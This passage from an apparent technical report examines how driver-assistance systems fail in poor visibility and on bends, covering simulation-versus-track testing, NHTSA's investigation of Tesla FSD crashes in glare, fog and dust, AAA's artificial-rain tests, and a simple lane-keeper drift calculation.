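Simulation produced failures that didn't occur on the real track and missed others that did. The simulated car's motion was inaccurate, with left turns about 45% too tight. Still, using a real car didn't help the camera network when its images were simulated, whereas using real images did. When the LiDAR program received the obstacles' true positions, it completed all eight real runs. For both systems, sensor data mattered more than the car's motion. This supports the Passat study's approach of perturbing real sensor data, though there were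 few runs and both small-car studies took place indoors.

There is also evidence that tests on recorded data can be better than the Passat results suggest. *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) repeated an earlier simulator study, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), and added a small physical car. The earlier study had found that tests on recorded images missed many failures, but it averaged the network's error over the whole drive and took the correct steering from an autopilot that followed a different path. The 2023 study measured the error only just before each failure and took the correct steering from similar-looking training images. Large errors on individual images then agreed well with the car's failures, both in simulation and on the real track.

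This fits the pixelation example, where an average over a long period could hide several seconds of bad steering. But testers have to let the car drive until it fails before they know which moments to examine.

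## What the record of deployed driving systems shows

Evidence from cars in everyday use includes crash reports, regulators' investigations, recalls, data recorded by the cars, and disengagement reports, in which companies that test automated cars list the occasions when the automation switched off or a driver took over. These sources cover real perturbations in natural combinations, but nobody controls the conditions, so a crash in fog doesn't show that the car would have been safe on the same road in clear air. Track tests of cars on sale allow more control, but the weather in them is usually artificial.

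### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is Tesla's driver-assistance software, which drives the car but requires a person to supervise it and take over when necessary. In October 2024, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone.

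| Date | Stage | Estimated vehicles | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2024 | Preliminary evaluation opens | 2,410,002 | 4 |
| 18 March 2026 | Upgrade to an engineering analysis | 3,203,754 | 9, plus 6 incidents to examine |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA requests more data from Tesla | no new estimate | 9 |

In 2024, the suspected defect was a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. By the time of NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), it had narrowed to a failure of the degradation detection system, which is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. Tesla introduced this system when it began to remove radar from its cars in mid-2021 and rely on cameras alone.

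NHTSA suspects that glare or dust hides the road from the cameras, the detection system fails to detect the loss of visibility, and the driver gets no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions. NHTSA reports that in each of these, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

On 27 June 2024, Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023, and the next day it began developing an update to the detection system. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

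An engineering analysis is typically the step before a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Tesla's answers to the July request were due on 12 August 2026, but no recall or published reply was known by early December.

### Warning too often or too late

A system that detects poor visibility can also give false alarms. Suppose visibility is poor in one minute out of every 1,000, and the system detects 95% of the poor minutes but also gives a warning in 1% of the clear ones. In 100,000 minutes, it gives 95 correct warnings and 999 false ones, so drivers may learn to ignore it. If a higher threshold cuts the false warnings to 100 but also lowers the detection rate to 60%, the number of missed minutes rises from 5 to 40. (These figures are invented.)

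Several questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) concern this trade-off. NHTSA asks for the system's thresholds, its numbers of correct and false detections, and how many of its training examples show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led to more missed detections. Another question asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. NHTSA also requests all material related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limitations of a camera-only system.

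On the day it sent this letter, NHTSA closed a 2022 investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) attributes the decision to a low demonstrated hazard. The investigation wasn't specifically about visibility, but its closure suggests that unnecessary braking has so far been less dangerous than a missed obstacle. A manufacturer that mainly responds to complaints about false alarms could make its cars less safe.

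### Why nine crashes don't give a failure rate

Most of the laboratory tests measured only how often the controller failed under a given perturbation. A crash also depends on how often the car meets the condition and whether the driver steps in. If we ignore crashes that happen despite a timely warning,

crashes per mile ≈ c·f·w·h,

where c is the number of encounters with the condition per mile, f is the chance that the controller fails in it, w is the chance that no timely warning comes, and h is the chance that an unwarned driver doesn't prevent the crash. Even if we knew the crash rate, c and w, we couldn't tell a controller that fails half the time with drivers who miss one failure in 1,000 from a controller that fails once in 1,000 encounters with drivers who miss half the failures.

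NHTSA's published documents also don't give the number of miles that FSD has driven in fog, glare or dust. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by visibility. The number of vehicles in the investigation, 3.2 million, can't substitute for mileage because drivers may rarely use FSD in a car equipped with it. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD HW3 owners got the Elon Musk answer they've waited for* (2026) gives 1.74 million active FSD customers in the third quarter of 2026, but this includes customers outside the United States.

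Tesla publishes average distances between major collisions, which it defines as crashes that deploy an airbag. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives 5.1 to 5.7 million miles with FSD and about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The manual-driving figure is a better comparison than the US average of about 699,000 miles, which includes older cars and different kinds of driving. Still, drivers choose when to use FSD and may take over on the most difficult stretches.

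Averages like these can hide a serious weakness in fog. If 1% of FSD miles are driven in poor visibility and the crash rate there is ten times the rate in clear conditions, the overall crash rate is only 9% higher than the clear-conditions rate. Even if the mileage were known and every crash were reported, nine crashes would be enough to estimate the rate only to within a factor of about two in either direction.

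Crash reporting is probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Seven of the nine crashes came from mandatory crash reports or the media and two from Tesla, and NHTSA lists no owner complaints. In a separate investigation of traffic violations with FSD engaged, such as running red lights, NHTSA lists 58 incidents, 44 of them from owner complaints. Perhaps drivers notice the car running a red light more easily than they notice glare impairing its cameras, so near misses in glare may go unrecorded.

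Crash reports also omit much of what an engineer would want to know. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, October 2026) describes a fatal crash for which Tesla reported that its driver assistance was engaged but redacted parts of the record. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more such deaths, found in similarly redacted records. Software reported as engaged did not necessarily cause the crash. Under NHTSA's July letter, a crash counts if FSD was active at any point in the preceding 15 seconds, so at 70 mph a driver could have taken over up to 470 m before the impact.

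The nine crashes also happened with versions of FSD older than version 15, which Tesla began to roll out in November 2026. According to UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*, Tesla claims that new image-processing software improves its "critical intervention metric" by a factor of 25, but doesn't give the underlying numbers. The improvement could be from one critical intervention every 100 miles to one every 2,500, or from one every 10,000 miles to one every 250,000. The new version also monitors the driver's attention less strictly in its faster driving profiles. In the formula, f may therefore have fallen while h rose, and a change in the crash rate wouldn't show how much either had changed.

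Outsiders cannot tell how much of the software involved in a crash was a neural network. In production lane keeping, a network often finds the lane lines and a conventional program steers. A crash could result from an error by the network, the steering program, the system that should have warned the driver, or the driver.

### Track tests in artificial rain

In 2021, the American motoring association AAA tested lane keeping and automatic emergency braking in four popular crossover cars on a closed course, and reported the results in *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance*. The cars are now five model years old, so the results don't describe cars on sale in 2026.

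Automotive Fleet reports that in simulated rain, the cars left their lane in 69% of lane-keeping runs. When approaching a stopped vehicle, they hit it in 17% of runs at 25 mph and 33% at 35 mph. Stopping distance almost doubles between these speeds, which leaves less room for late detection.

AAA sprayed water on the windscreen, and none of it reached the road or the tyres, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, so a slippery road can't have caused the lane departures. The test perturbed the input but not the plant, whereas real rain perturbs both. Some of the 69% may also come from bends or markings that the cars would have handled badly in dry weather. Since runs with the same car tend to succeed or fail together, tests of four cars provide much less information than the number of runs suggests.

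AAA also dirtied the windscreens with a mixture of insects, dirt and water, which didn't affect overall performance. However, mud on the Passat's windscreen made the original network fail in all three runs. These results aren't directly comparable because the tests used different systems and types of dirt, and the dirt presumably blocked different amounts of the camera's view.

### Faded lines and sharp bends

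Recordings from ordinary driving can show which conditions are common when lane keeping fails. In *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a public dataset from production cars and examined the signals on each car's internal network to find where in the system a failure began. The most important individual factors were faded lane markings, low contrast between the markings and the road, and sharp bends. Certain combinations of factors made failure much more likely.

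A sharp bend can expose a weakness in the steering rule even when the camera works perfectly, unlike faded markings and low contrast, which affect what the camera sees. Wang and colleagues found that the cars drifted towards the outside of bends, and that this drift grew linearly with curvature. Human drivers steer slightly towards the inside.

The invented lane keeper from the first section behaves in the same way. On a bend of curvature κ (one divided by the radius), it needs a constant steering angle of Lκ. But once its heading follows the road, its rule produces a steering angle only if the car is off centre. It therefore settles at a distance of

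Lκ/k1

towards the outside. With L = 2.7 m and k1 = 0.05, this is 11 cm on a bend with a radius of 500 m and 22 cm at 250 m. On a bend tighter than about 64 m, the offset exceeds the 0.85 m margin and the car leaves its lane, although its sensors, weights and motors are all in order. Production cars have more elaborate controllers, so this is only one possible explanation for their drift. It does show why a lane departure on a bend with faded lines isn't necessarily a vision failure.

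*Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026), a study of lane keeping that doesn't warn the driver, reports that earlier studies established when and why cars fail to detect lane lines, but not what information the cars then give their drivers. There is also no generally accepted procedure for testing lane keeping beyond what regulations require. In the formula above, we know more about f than about w, although the NHTSA investigation is mostly about w.

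### Laboratory perturbations and field cases

The artificial fog and glare in the laboratory tests most closely match the conditions in the NHTSA crashes, and AAA's spray resembles the raindrop filters. Low contrast appears in the road recordings and also limits Tesla's driverless taxis. In October 2026, the Hindi-language newspaper Amar Ujala reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said detecting small animals on dark roads was the main obstacle to running the taxis later at night. In Austin, the taxis stopped at 11 pm. Waymo's taxis, which use LiDAR and radar as well as cameras, run all night, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors.

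The simulated lane-keeping tests and the NHTSA crashes involved similar conditions but different failures. The tests used roads without other traffic and counted lane departures and timeouts, whereas the crashes included cars that hit a pedestrian or failed to detect the vehicle ahead. A network could pass every fog test in a lane-keeping simulator and still fail in these ways. A more relevant test would put a slow vehicle or a pedestrian in the fog and record when the controller detects it and when the driver gets a warning.

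None of the crashes and failures in this section is attributed to optimised pixel noise, a pattern painted on the road, a pruned network, a memory fault, a wrong control rate or a camera that had slipped on its mount. But NHTSA selected its crashes by visibility, and AAA tested only its own test conditions, so neither would have found such a case. A flipped bit could also disappear when the computer reloads the network, so a crash it caused might look like an ordinary detection failure. To look for these faults, investigators would need the stored weights, memory error logs and camera calibration from the moment of the crash. In its July letter, NHTSA asked for software versions, videos and signals from the car's internal network, but didn't specifically ask for those records.
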